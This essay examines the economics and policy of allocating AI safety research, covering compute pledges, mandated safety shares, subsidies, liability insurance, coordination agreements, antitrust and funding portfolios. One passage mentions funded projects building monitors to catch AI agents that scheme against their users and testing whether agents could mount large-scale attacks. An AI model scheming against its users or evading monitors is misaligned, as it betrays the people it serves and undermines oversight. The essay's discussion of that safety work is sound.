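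The companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Citations partly reflect fame, but they are some evidence that published company research benefits other researchers, as the public goods argument assumes.

These counts don't show what share of safety research stays secret. A company that publishes 20 safety papers a year may have completed 25 studies or 200, and only the company knows which.

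### Uneven is not the same as mistaken

It seems fairly clear that far more people test and adjust existing models than work on theory, but these counts alone don't show that anyone should move. In the earlier example of ten researchers, the same split of eight and two was a mistake if both solutions were worth having, but the best split if the agendas were two routes to the same result.

The best division of researchers depends on marginal value, which a count cannot measure. But a count can help show what someone would have to believe to think the present division is right. Suppose 100 people work on testing and 10 on theory, and the value of each agenda grows with the logarithm of the number of people, as in the example of the five developers. The next person would then add equal value to either agenda only if testing were ten times as important as theory. If value grows with the square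 root of the number, returns diminish more slowly, and testing needs to be only about 3.2 times as important. So two people who agree on the count and on the importance of each agenda can still disagree about where the next researcher should go if they disagree about how quickly returns diminish.

People can also disagree about which work matters. Strauss and colleagues think companies pay too little attention to the harm that AI products already do, and they partly blame a preoccupation with human extinction. Wentworth wants more people working to prevent extinction. Both could find the same table of agendas badly unbalanced but want to move people in opposite directions.

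Counts by employer also don't show whether researchers are well allocated. If 15% of technical safety researchers work at developers, that may be too many or too few, depending on what an additional researcher would accomplish at a developer compared with METR or a university.

### What evidence would help

Funders could learn something about marginal value from the proposals they nearly rejected. Suppose a foundation ranks 60 proposals and funds the best 20. The results of those ranked 18th to 20th show what its last few grants achieved, whereas the average of all 20 mostly reflects the best ones. If the lowest-ranked theory grants repeatedly did more good than the lowest-ranked testing grants, the foundation would have a reason to move money towards theory. It could also find out what happened to the projects ranked just below the cutoff, some of which will have gone ahead with other money.

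Wentworth's account predicts that researchers leave hard problems sooner than easy ones. Records of people who changed agendas or gave up would test this, whereas a simple count includes only the people who stayed. To judge crowding out, one would need to know the size of each developer's safety teams, and how much compute they had, before and after an outside body took over some of their work.

Surveys could ask researchers where one more person would do the most good. On the FAR.AI panel, Gleave put nearly this question to a handful of speakers, but they could not represent the field. A large survey can also mislead if few people answer. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a questionnaire, 150 reply, and 90 of those say that theory is neglected. That is 60% of the replies, but the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9% to 94%, depending on what the other 850 think. People who feel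 strongly that their own agenda lacks support are probably more likely to reply. Asking each person to compare agendas other than their own would help.

All of these methods need some measure of success. Researchers can check whether developers adopted a safeguard and whether it stopped attacks, but a theory about AI systems much more capable than today's may not get a real test until such systems exist. By then, it is too late to use the result to decide how many people should work on the theory.

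## Remedies that change what developers pay for

Some remedies are meant to change what a safety researcher costs a developer or brings in. Governments could require a minimum amount of safety work, pay for part of it, or make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Developers could also bind themselves by contract or agree to a common limit on how fast they build more capable models. AI companies have little experience with these remedies, so most of the evidence comes from theory.

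### Pledged and required shares

In the five-developer example, the developers employ a total of 100 safety researchers when each decides separately. A rule requiring each to employ 100 would produce the 500 they would choose jointly. No developer would fall behind by complying, because the rule would bind the others too, but a developer that promised alone to employ 100 could fall behind.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work who said it never received that compute. According to Quartz's summary of the reports, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. When the team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May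 2024, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was folding the team into broader research. These accounts of the missing compute rely on unnamed sources.

The pledge was also vague. One of the sources said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Because the pledge covered only compute OpenAI already had, a growing company could meet it with a shrinking share of its total compute. If compute doubled every six months, 20% of the original stock would be 5% of the total after one year and just over 1% after two. Outsiders would struggle to check such a pledge from published figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, divides spending at three AI companies into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but does not list safety separately.

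In a 2024 *Science* article, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic seems to be well below that. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the company's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. The estimate relied on rough labels, and it isn't directly comparable to the proposed third because budgets also include salaries.

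The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes legal minimums, instead of pledges, for how developers use their compute. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, so safety would receive at least five sixths of all research compute. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise as regulators learned to enforce it.

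A minimum share addresses the shortage of safety research but could worsen the other two failures. A developer can meet it with whatever safety work helps its own products most and ignore neglected agendas. It may also hire the extra staff from universities, governments and bodies such as METR. The proposal partly deals with this by counting compute donated to outside non-profits toward the minimum, which would give their researchers one less reason to leave. But a rule about compute does not guarantee any jobs, because a few people running very large experiments could use up a developer's whole allocation.

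### Relabelling capability research

A developer required to spend a share of its compute on safety can evade the rule most easily by labeling capability research as safety research. Suppose a real safety project would be worth 3 to the developer, and a capability project using the same compute would be worth 14, including 12 from customers taken from rivals. If nobody can tell the two projects apart, the developer will choose the capability project and label it safety research.

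The AI Futures Project would require developers to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety allocation, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. In the example, rivals would then make the same improvement, so the 12 would disappear and the capability project would be worth only 2. The developer would do better to run the real safety project. Auditors would mostly have to check that the developer had published the work, and would not need to decide what counts as safety.

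This works only if real safety research is worth enough to the developer. If the safety project were worth 1 instead of 3, the developer would still choose the capability project and publish it, and every rival would become more capable too. Research on catastrophic risks could well be worth too little to developers. Starting at 5% limits the damage, since the proposal treats this as a small enough share that losing all of it to capability research would not matter much.

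Publication can also make safety research less useful, because a developer may keep its newest models and methods out of experiments it has to publish. Its researchers would then study systems that differ from the ones it sells. The proposal would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more. Alternatively, auditors would judge directly whether work is safety research, estimate how much the developer's own models would gain from it, and adjust the required share to match. This alternative would protect secrets, but it would bring back the difficult judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

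Much technical alignment work is also capability research, so even a developer that tries to obey the rule may not know how to label that work.

### Who gives up the compute

Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two in a scenario like the race model's, with the same dangerous period of 18 months at full speed but only one developer. A regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth, and no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

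Capability advances on schedule if the compute for safety comes from customers. Taking it from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each more powerful model. It also keeps each model in use for longer before the period ends, which adds some danger. On balance, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard in the scenario than a unit taken from customers.

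However, slowing capability research may also harm customers more, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when that research is finished. Gan finds that the better source of extra compute depends on how much of the developer's compute customers could use at that point. If they could use more than 63.5%, customers should give up the extra compute now. If they could use less, capability research should give up some too.

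The table shows some of the best rules Gan found. In the last row, customers can never use more than 45% of the compute. In the three rows above it, customers fund all the extra safety research.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant increase in safety | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
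| Early increase, then back to 5% | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Early increase, reduced in stages | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |
| Constant increase, partly from capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

The fall from 75% to 51% therefore requires no delay in capability. Safety research does more good when it is done early because it reduces the danger of every later model. Customers also lose less, because early models are weaker and the developer has less compute to serve them with.

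As in the race model, these percentages come from a scenario and are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the best staged rule reduces it to 14%. The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the best human experts at everything. If the danger continued past that point and faded only as safety research continued, a constant increase would leave the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

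The threshold is just as sensitive. If capability research used more than about 64% of compute, slowing it would sacrifice so little that it should contribute however much customers could use. Anthropic's share prospectus implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. The threshold itself ranges from 43% to 240% depending on how quickly extra services lose their value to customers, and a threshold above 100% means that capability research should always contribute.

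Gan's model doesn't include employees, so it leaves out another reason to take the compute from capability research. Doing so leaves some skilled people with less to do, and some of them could move to safety research, whereas taking compute from customers frees hardly anyone who could do that work.

Gan also tests what happens if the regulator has to fix the shares before knowing whether safety research speeds up capability. If it does not, the chance of catastrophe under the main limit on lost services is within 0.15 percentage points of what an informed regulator could achieve with constant shares. If it does, the difference can reach 5.9 points, because an informed regulator would have known that it could require more safety research without customers losing too many services. Knowing how much research counts as both safety and capability research would therefore help a regulator even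 if no developer relabelled any research.

### Subsidies

A government could also pay part of the cost of each safety researcher. In the five-developer example, a subsidy of 0.8 per researcher would cut the employer's cost from 1 to 0.2. The developers would then keep hiring until 100/*S* = 0.2, which gives the joint optimum of 500. The government would pay 400, and the developers would still pay 100 in total.

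Subsidizing the safety researchers a developer employs is cheaper than paying for outside research. Outside funding would crowd out developers' own researchers, so a foundation that wanted a total of 500 would have to pay for all of them. A developer receives the subsidy only for the researchers it keeps.

Racing makes subsidies much more expensive. If hiring a safety researcher also reduces a developer's lead by an amount worth 1, the same as her salary, the subsidy has to rise to 1.8. Scarcity would also divert part of the subsidy into higher pay for people who already worked in safety. If only 300 qualified people existed, a subsidy of 0.8 would let developers hire all of them, but competition between developers would raise salaries from 1 to about 1.13.

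A subsidy also rewards relabelling, since a developer receives another 0.8 for each capability researcher it calls a safety researcher. Gan cites a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) in which taxes on AI fall short because developers disagree about the risk. A single subsidy rate could fall short for the same reason, since a developer that sees little danger would need a much larger subsidy to hire as many safety researchers as one that sees more. Trout lists tax incentives for safety among several market-based proposals, but nobody seems to have measured how AI developers would respond to them.

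### Liability and a mutual insurer

Liability addresses the harm that developers do to outsiders. In the example, people outside the industry together gain 1,500 ln(*S*) from safety research. If courts made the five developers pay for this harm in equal parts, each would gain 400 ln(*S*) from safety research instead of 100 ln(*S*), and together they would employ 400 researchers instead of 100. This is still fewer than the 2,000 that would be best for society, because each developer ignores how much its research reduces what the other four pay.

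A developer can also escape liability by having too little money to pay, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a developer owns 100 and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost other people 1,000. A precaution that costs 2 would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm from 10 to 5, so it is worth taking. But the developer can lose only the 100 it owns, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss from 1 to 0.5. The developer skips the precaution because it costs more than the 0.5 it saves.

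Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the developer had to carry cover for the full 1,000, a fair premium would be 10 without the precaution and 5 with it, so the developer would save 5 by spending 2. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, insurance creates what economists call moral hazard. The developer pays the same premium either way and has even less reason to be careful than before, because the insurer now bears the loss.

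Trout says insurers can reduce it by monitoring their customers, making them pay part of each loss, and refusing to cover anyone who ignores a safety standard. Insurers can also do safety research and share the results. Some have enforced safety codes, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have set premiums too low to win business, or helped customers limit their liability by complying only on paper and hiding information.

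Trout therefore recommends a narrow insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. He would like a single specialised insurer to cover the few leading developers, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer satisfy the rule with a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the one company it covers.

A mutual could also reduce free riding on research. In the example, the five developers together gain 2,000 ln(*S*) once they are liable for harm to outsiders. If they owned one insurer that paid for research for all of them, it would keep adding researchers until the total reached 2,000. It would have a reason to pay for general methods that no developer would fund alone, since a method that prevented accidents at all five would reduce all its claims. An insurer with competitors would hesitate to fund such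 methods because its rivals' customers would benefit too.

But nobody has good data on how likely an AI catastrophe is, so the premiums would be partly guesswork. A developer could also mislead the insurer about what its models can do. The mutual can run out of money, which brings back the original problem for the largest disasters, and no insurer could pay a claim after human extinction. Insurance therefore gives developers a reason to prevent serious accidents that people would survive, but it helps with worse ones only if the same research prevents both.

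### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Developers could try to close the gap without a government. Suppose five developers consider a contract that requires each to employ 100 safety researchers, but takes effect only if all five sign. None can free ride, because one refusal cancels the contract for everyone. If all five sign, each gains about 80 compared with deciding separately. But each may still wait for the others to sign.

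A dominant assurance contract, which the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998, removes the reason to wait. The organiser promises to pay each signer a small bonus, say 5, if the contract fails.

| | The other four all sign | At least one of the others refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | Gain of 80 | Gain of 5 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |

Signing is now the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the others do. All five therefore sign, and the organiser never has to pay the bonus.

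The contract has to require all five developers to sign. If four signatures were enough, a developer that expected the other four to sign would do better to stay out, because it could use the research of their 400 people without paying for any of them. It would end up with about 599 after costs, compared with 521 if it signed. But requiring everyone to sign gives each developer a veto. A developer that gained only 20 ln(*S*) from safety research would refuse, because signing would bring it 32 and cost it 100. The organiser would then owe the other four 20 in bonuses, and safety research would not increase. The example also assumes that the organiser knows roughly what each developer would gain. Even then, a signatory could cheat by relabelling staff.

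*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by developers to give away a large share of any enormous profits they make from AI. The pledge, called a windfall clause, takes effect only if every competitor has signed. Because the winner keeps less, developers have less reason to cut safety in order to win.

Bova and colleagues add the clause to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. If two developers know each other's capabilities and consider losing as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster in that model is 67%. By Bova and colleagues' formulas, it falls to about 52% if each developer pledges half of the prize to causes it values half as much as keeping the money. Each developer's expected payoff rises from about 0.17 to 0.24, where 1 is the value of winning safely without a pledge, so both would want to sign. Bova and colleagues also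 find clauses that guarantee complete safety in theory and still leave every developer better off, provided that developers sign before any of them is clearly ahead.

The hardest part is making the winner pay, because a company with enormous profits from AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues show that developers would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but the winner might still not want to pay after the race. The clause also gives developers only an indirect reason to do more safety research. It could do more if the donations funded outside safety research, but the money would arrive after the most dangerous race was over.

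### A common limit on speed

One remedy for the race is to limit how fast developers may advance. In the race example, hiring a safety researcher costs a developer 1 in salary and reduces its lead by an amount worth 1, and the five developers employ 50 in total. Under a common speed limit, a developer already at the limit loses no ground by hiring for safety, so the total rises to 100. It remains far below 500 because the developers still free ride on each other's research.

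Slower progress also gives the same people more time. If the dangerous period lasts 30 months instead of 18, the original 50 researchers can do 1,500 person-months of work before it ends instead of 900, and 100 researchers can do 3,000. Some capability researchers might also move to safety work, as they did when Anthropic delayed training its next model. But Anthropic chose that delay voluntarily, and under a general limit other companies might move their spare staff to products instead.

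In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to help prepare for such a limit. They requested tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). IFP, an American think tank, noted that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims and could support many different policies.

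IFP suggested a conditional version in which the government would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would move its compute and skilled staff from that work to safety research, protection against misuse, or wider use of existing models. People who doubt that AI will soon automate its own development could accept this plan, because if they are right it will never take effect.

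In September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which the news agency ANI summarised as independent evaluators inside companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Amodei wanted developers to spend the time gained on safety research. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can make a limit enforceable, but admitting them does not by itself slow development.

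The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, appoint an independent outside auditor and set up a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, no limit on speed and no minimum for safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that in its race model such an accord would not slow developers, because each would still gain as much as before from going faster. The audits could still lead to more safety work, and auditors who know the companies well would be useful if a government later imposed a binding rule. But the accord does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

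In the same model, the race would also slow if every developer published its capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace they would jointly choose. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some results, and foreign rivals could read whatever was published.

### Enforcement, foreign rivals and lost benefits

A developer could get around a limit on its research compute by paying an outside company to generate training data with the developer's models, training on records of customers' conversations, or stockpiling data before the limit starts. The AI Futures Project would ban the first two and put auditors inside each company with the same access as trusted employees. Those auditors would have to come from the same small group as safety researchers.

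The project's preferred long-term rule limits risk instead of compute. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a ceiling, for example 1% a month. Developers would then have a direct reason to pay for any safety work that lowered their estimates. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use these subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. The project also admits that a monthly ceiling may not encourage research that takes years to help, the kind developers already neglect most.

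Competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law, since an agreement to delay products can also keep prices high. A law that sets the limit would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would not be making the agreement themselves.

Foreign rivals limit how long one country can hold back. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn a great deal from American models and methods. The common rule in the race model requires a delay much longer than a year. If developers in the model can delay by at most 12 months, the best rule lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 47%, and achieves about two fifths of the improvement possible without that limit.

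A slowdown would also postpone benefits. IFP mentions faster economic growth and new cures for diseases, and people who die before a cure arrives would not benefit from it. IFP argues that a limit on automated AI research could still allow faster progress than today's, and that moving compute to customers would spread the benefits of existing models more widely. It also fears that a government with no plan might react to a serious incident with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

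When to start depends on how close the danger is. Members of the AI Futures Project agree that developers should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, and their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether a sharp slowdown would do good today. All of them support trying a milder version now, and they consider a required safety share of 5% to 20% the most useful trial, partly because nobody yet knows how much of the work developers should have to publish.

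## Remedies that coordinate funders, developers and researchers

Some bad allocations would disappear if people knew what others were planning. Suppose two foundations can each afford one project. Both think a new safety test would be worth 10, a piece of theory 7, and a second version of the test only 2 more. If neither knows the other's plans, both fund the test, and the two grants are worth 12. If they share their plans first, one funds the test and the other funds the theory, and the grants are worth 17. Sharing plans is enough here because both foundations already wanted the largest total.

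Talking to each other would not help two developers who each gain by leaving safety research to the other. But communication takes far less money and effort than a subsidy or a new liability law, and researchers, companies, funders and governments have all tried to coordinate this way on a larger scale.

### Shared lists of priorities

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what technical safety research should cover. Participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from several government safety institutes. A committee of eight had drafted a list of topics from existing reports and research agendas, and revised it after several rounds of comments. Participants spoke for themselves, so the list does not commit their employers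 to anything.

The final version of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how serious a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a system after its release and intervening when necessary, which is broader than the AI control described earlier. The three areas contain 13 topics, from the science of measurement to society's ability to withstand AI-related shocks, but exclude policy research.

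The document also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where rivals would gain by sharing what they know. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. Some AI safety advances likewise give a company little advantage over its rivals, and an AI accident can harm everyone. Song and colleagues think rivals could also gain from sharing thresholds for unacceptable risk, some ways of verifying what a system does, and warnings that a new model could help criminals. They are more cautious about sharing methods for drawing additional dangerous abilities out of a model, because these could be sensitive.

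This is a useful way to find research that companies could publish with little loss to themselves, but it does less to settle who pays for that research. If Airbus would publish a safety study anyway, Boeing can still save money by waiting for it.

Nearly every technical safety researcher already works on one of the 13 topics, so the list gives hardly anyone a reason to switch. A shorter list would move more people, but it might move them all to the same topic. A list spreads people out only if it also records who is working on each topic. Suppose 30 newcomers read a list of ten topics that each need three people. Even if everyone picks at random instead of following fashion, about four of the topics will end up with fewer than three people. A sign-up sheet that showed how many people had already chosen each topic would let the newcomers fill all ten.

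The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried to spread researchers across problems by arranging the questions in *Our priority research areas* by discipline and suggesting that readers go straight to their own. An economist and a mathematician can start from the same list and end up on different problems. The institute warns applicants not to take the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance, since it describes some topics in more detail mainly because its staff and collaborators have worked on them.

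Applicants may still favour the topics described in most detail, since those are easier to write proposals about. If so, the list draws newcomers towards topics its writers already know. The institute could check by comparing how many applications each topic received with how fully it was described. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or measured whether the Singapore list changed what anyone worked on.

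### Joint research by developers

Developers can avoid some duplication by doing research together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms this could take, including testing each other's models, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, pooling compute, and jointly building models for safety tests.

The main existing coordinating body is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members have a voluntary agreement to share safety information but have published very little about how it works, so outsiders cannot tell how much duplication it prevents.

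The Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one round of grants gave more than $5 million to 11 of the more than 100 organisations that applied. Their projects include tests of whether AI agents could carry out large-scale attacks, and monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users. The sums are small for this industry, in which a top OpenAI researcher can reportedly earn about as much in a year as the whole fund started with.

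The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money itself since then. Groups that test developers' models therefore now apply to an association of developers for this money. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which probably rules out the long theoretical work that companies neglect most.

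In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. This required no joint budget, and each company could find faults that the other's tests had missed. But they tested only models that were already public. Felstead would like such work to start earlier, but a company that shows a rival an unreleased model also reveals what it plans to sell next.

### What competition law allows

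American competition law bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some as illegal whatever the motive, including agreements to fix prices, divide a market or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead thinks joint testing, accident reports and jointly built test models would probably pass. A joint pause is much riskier because the companies would be agreeing to limit output.

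Two developers might agree that one will study interpretability and the other will study how to supervise more capable models. This would raise much less antitrust suspicion than an agreement that one will sell to businesses and the other to consumers, which would be a textbook case of dividing a market. It could still raise some, because many safety methods also improve products, so a promise to leave an agenda to a rival can amount to a promise not to improve a product.

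Developers that meet to raise safety standards could end up agreeing on how little to do. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French article on the legal risks of an AI slowdown, describes how European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already protects some joint research. Courts must judge a contract for a joint research venture by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Felstead thinks the law would probably cover shared methods for attacking models to find their faults. It excludes agreements that divide markets or restrict what companies sell, so it would not cover a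 pause. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, also calls the protection partial and adds that companies must consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

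Antitrust officials mostly agree with Lehane. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and that a former head said the law does not prohibit genuine safety work. The acting head also cited a 2014 statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement is a good model for sharing warnings and test results, but it doesn't settle whether developers may agree on when to release a model.

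Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. It would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun debating that bill in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The existing law on sharing information about cyber threats, which Felstead recommends as a model for AI, expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it.

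Companies also risk private lawsuits, which official reassurance does not prevent. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit accusing leading developers of coordinating to slow AI progress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in mid-November, still asked lawyers and economists whether existing law is enough.

Most of this argument is about slowing AI development. Joint research by developers is legally safer, and they could share far more of it than they do now without approaching the limits of the law. Their wish to protect commercial secrets is probably a greater obstacle than the law.

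### Funders that build a portfolio

A funder can correct crowding that individual researchers cannot, because it chooses a set of projects at once. Suppose a foundation can pay for two of three projects that aim at the same result. Projects A and B rely on the same method, which has a 50% chance of working, and if it works, both succeed. Project C relies on an independent method with a 30% chance. If the foundation's review panel ranks the proposals one by one, it picks A and B, and the chance of at least one success is 50%. If it compares pairs instead, it picks A and C, which raises the chance to 65%.

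The researcher on B has no such reason to switch to C, because her own chance of success would fall from 50% to 30%, while the funder doesn't mind whose project succeeds. The funder can also make the riskier project more attractive by funding it for longer, so that a researcher whose method fails still has time to find other work. The same approach could persuade two of the ten researchers in the earlier example to leave the crowded agenda.

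The AI Security Institute has built the clearest recent example. It launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives figures for each stage of the first round:

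| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Invited to submit a full proposal | 101 |
| Funded | 60 |

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000, enough to pay a few researchers for a couple of years. Some recipients also get free computing power and regular advice from the institute's alignment team. The projects come from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, will study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. A Stanford group hopes to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

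Few of these people would have met a safety organisation's usual hiring criteria, so the fund probably made the field more varied as well as larger. It added less geographical variety, since the 60 projects are in only eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The grants are too recent for anyone to judge what the research has achieved.

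The UK AI Security Institute's fund may not last long enough to keep everyone it attracted. In February, the institute said a second round would open in the summer. It later announced in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A younger researcher who gives up another career for a single grant takes a bigger risk than an economist who can return to economics after two years on alignment. A funder that wants people to move permanently has to convince them that more money will follow.

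The UK AI Security Institute also runs a Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project. The institute's *Grants* asks applicants to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is a sensible precaution against crowding out, but applicants know they have to claim this to get the money. The institute would learn more by finding out what happened to the projects it rejected.

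Among philanthropists, Coefficient Giving can see the most of the field, because it probably provides well over half of the money. If it notices that 20 groups have proposed similar tests, it can fund the best five and look for people to work on something else. A foundation that provides 2% of the money might see only two of those proposals and fund both. But when the largest funder misjudges an agenda, hardly anyone else has enough money to make up for it.

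### When funders make the same mistakes

Suppose a funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good but unusual project. If five funders judge it independently, and any of them could afford it, the chance that all five reject it is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If all five rely on the same advisers and make the same mistakes, the chance is still 30%, the same as with one funder.

AI safety has only 30 to 60 grantmakers, and they could easily come to share opinions without intending to, because they are likely to know many of the same people and read the same arguments. They also cannot easily find out when they are wrong, because no one can yet count the AI catastrophes a research agenda has prevented in the way that a mosquito net charity can count malaria cases. Grantmakers therefore rely on the judgement of respected researchers, many of whom depend on grants or work at AI companies.

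More AI safety funding may soon come from people at the AI developer Anthropic. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and its shares now trade publicly. If holders of its stock options gave 1% of their gain of about $98 billion to AI safety, they would provide nearly $1 billion, more than the field's grantmakers now give in a year.

These donors could distort the field even if all of them are sincere and nobody tells them where to give. People join Anthropic partly because they believe in its approach, and then learn much of what they know about safety from colleagues who believe in it too. They may be more willing to fund evaluations and alignment research that the company can use than campaigners who want governments to stop it. Research organisations would then grow faster than campaign groups.

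An evaluator that depends on donations from Anthropic's staff would put its own funding at risk if it concluded that Anthropic should stop training a model. An institute that tests drugs for the company that funds it has the same conflict of interest. Its researchers may be honest and the drugs may work, but if a drug fails, the institute will have to report this at the expense of its own budget.

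The outcome may be milder. Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree about many things, and some may donate to its critics. Governments and foundations with no stake in AI companies are also paying for more safety research. Grantmakers can adopt conflict-of-interest rules, such as barring people who own shares in a developer from decisions about groups that evaluate it. One could test the worry over the next five years by checking whether organisations that call for binding limits on developers grow more slowly than the rest of the field.

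The Alignment Project faces a smaller version of the problem. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, sits on the project's advisory board. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI has said its money will not influence which projects are chosen. The institute oversees the selection. Having many backers also helps, because the fund could lose any one of them and still pay for most of its projects.

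### Employers outside the race

Governments can also employ safety researchers directly. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Because it sells nothing, it can assign someone to a problem that may take ten years without losing customers or falling behind a rival. Its staff also have priority access to leading models, which few university researchers can get.

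That access depends on developers' cooperation, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with them. The institute also depends on politicians, who can cut its budget or change its purpose after an election. It employs researchers, funds others and publishes a list of priorities, so an error of judgement could affect all three.

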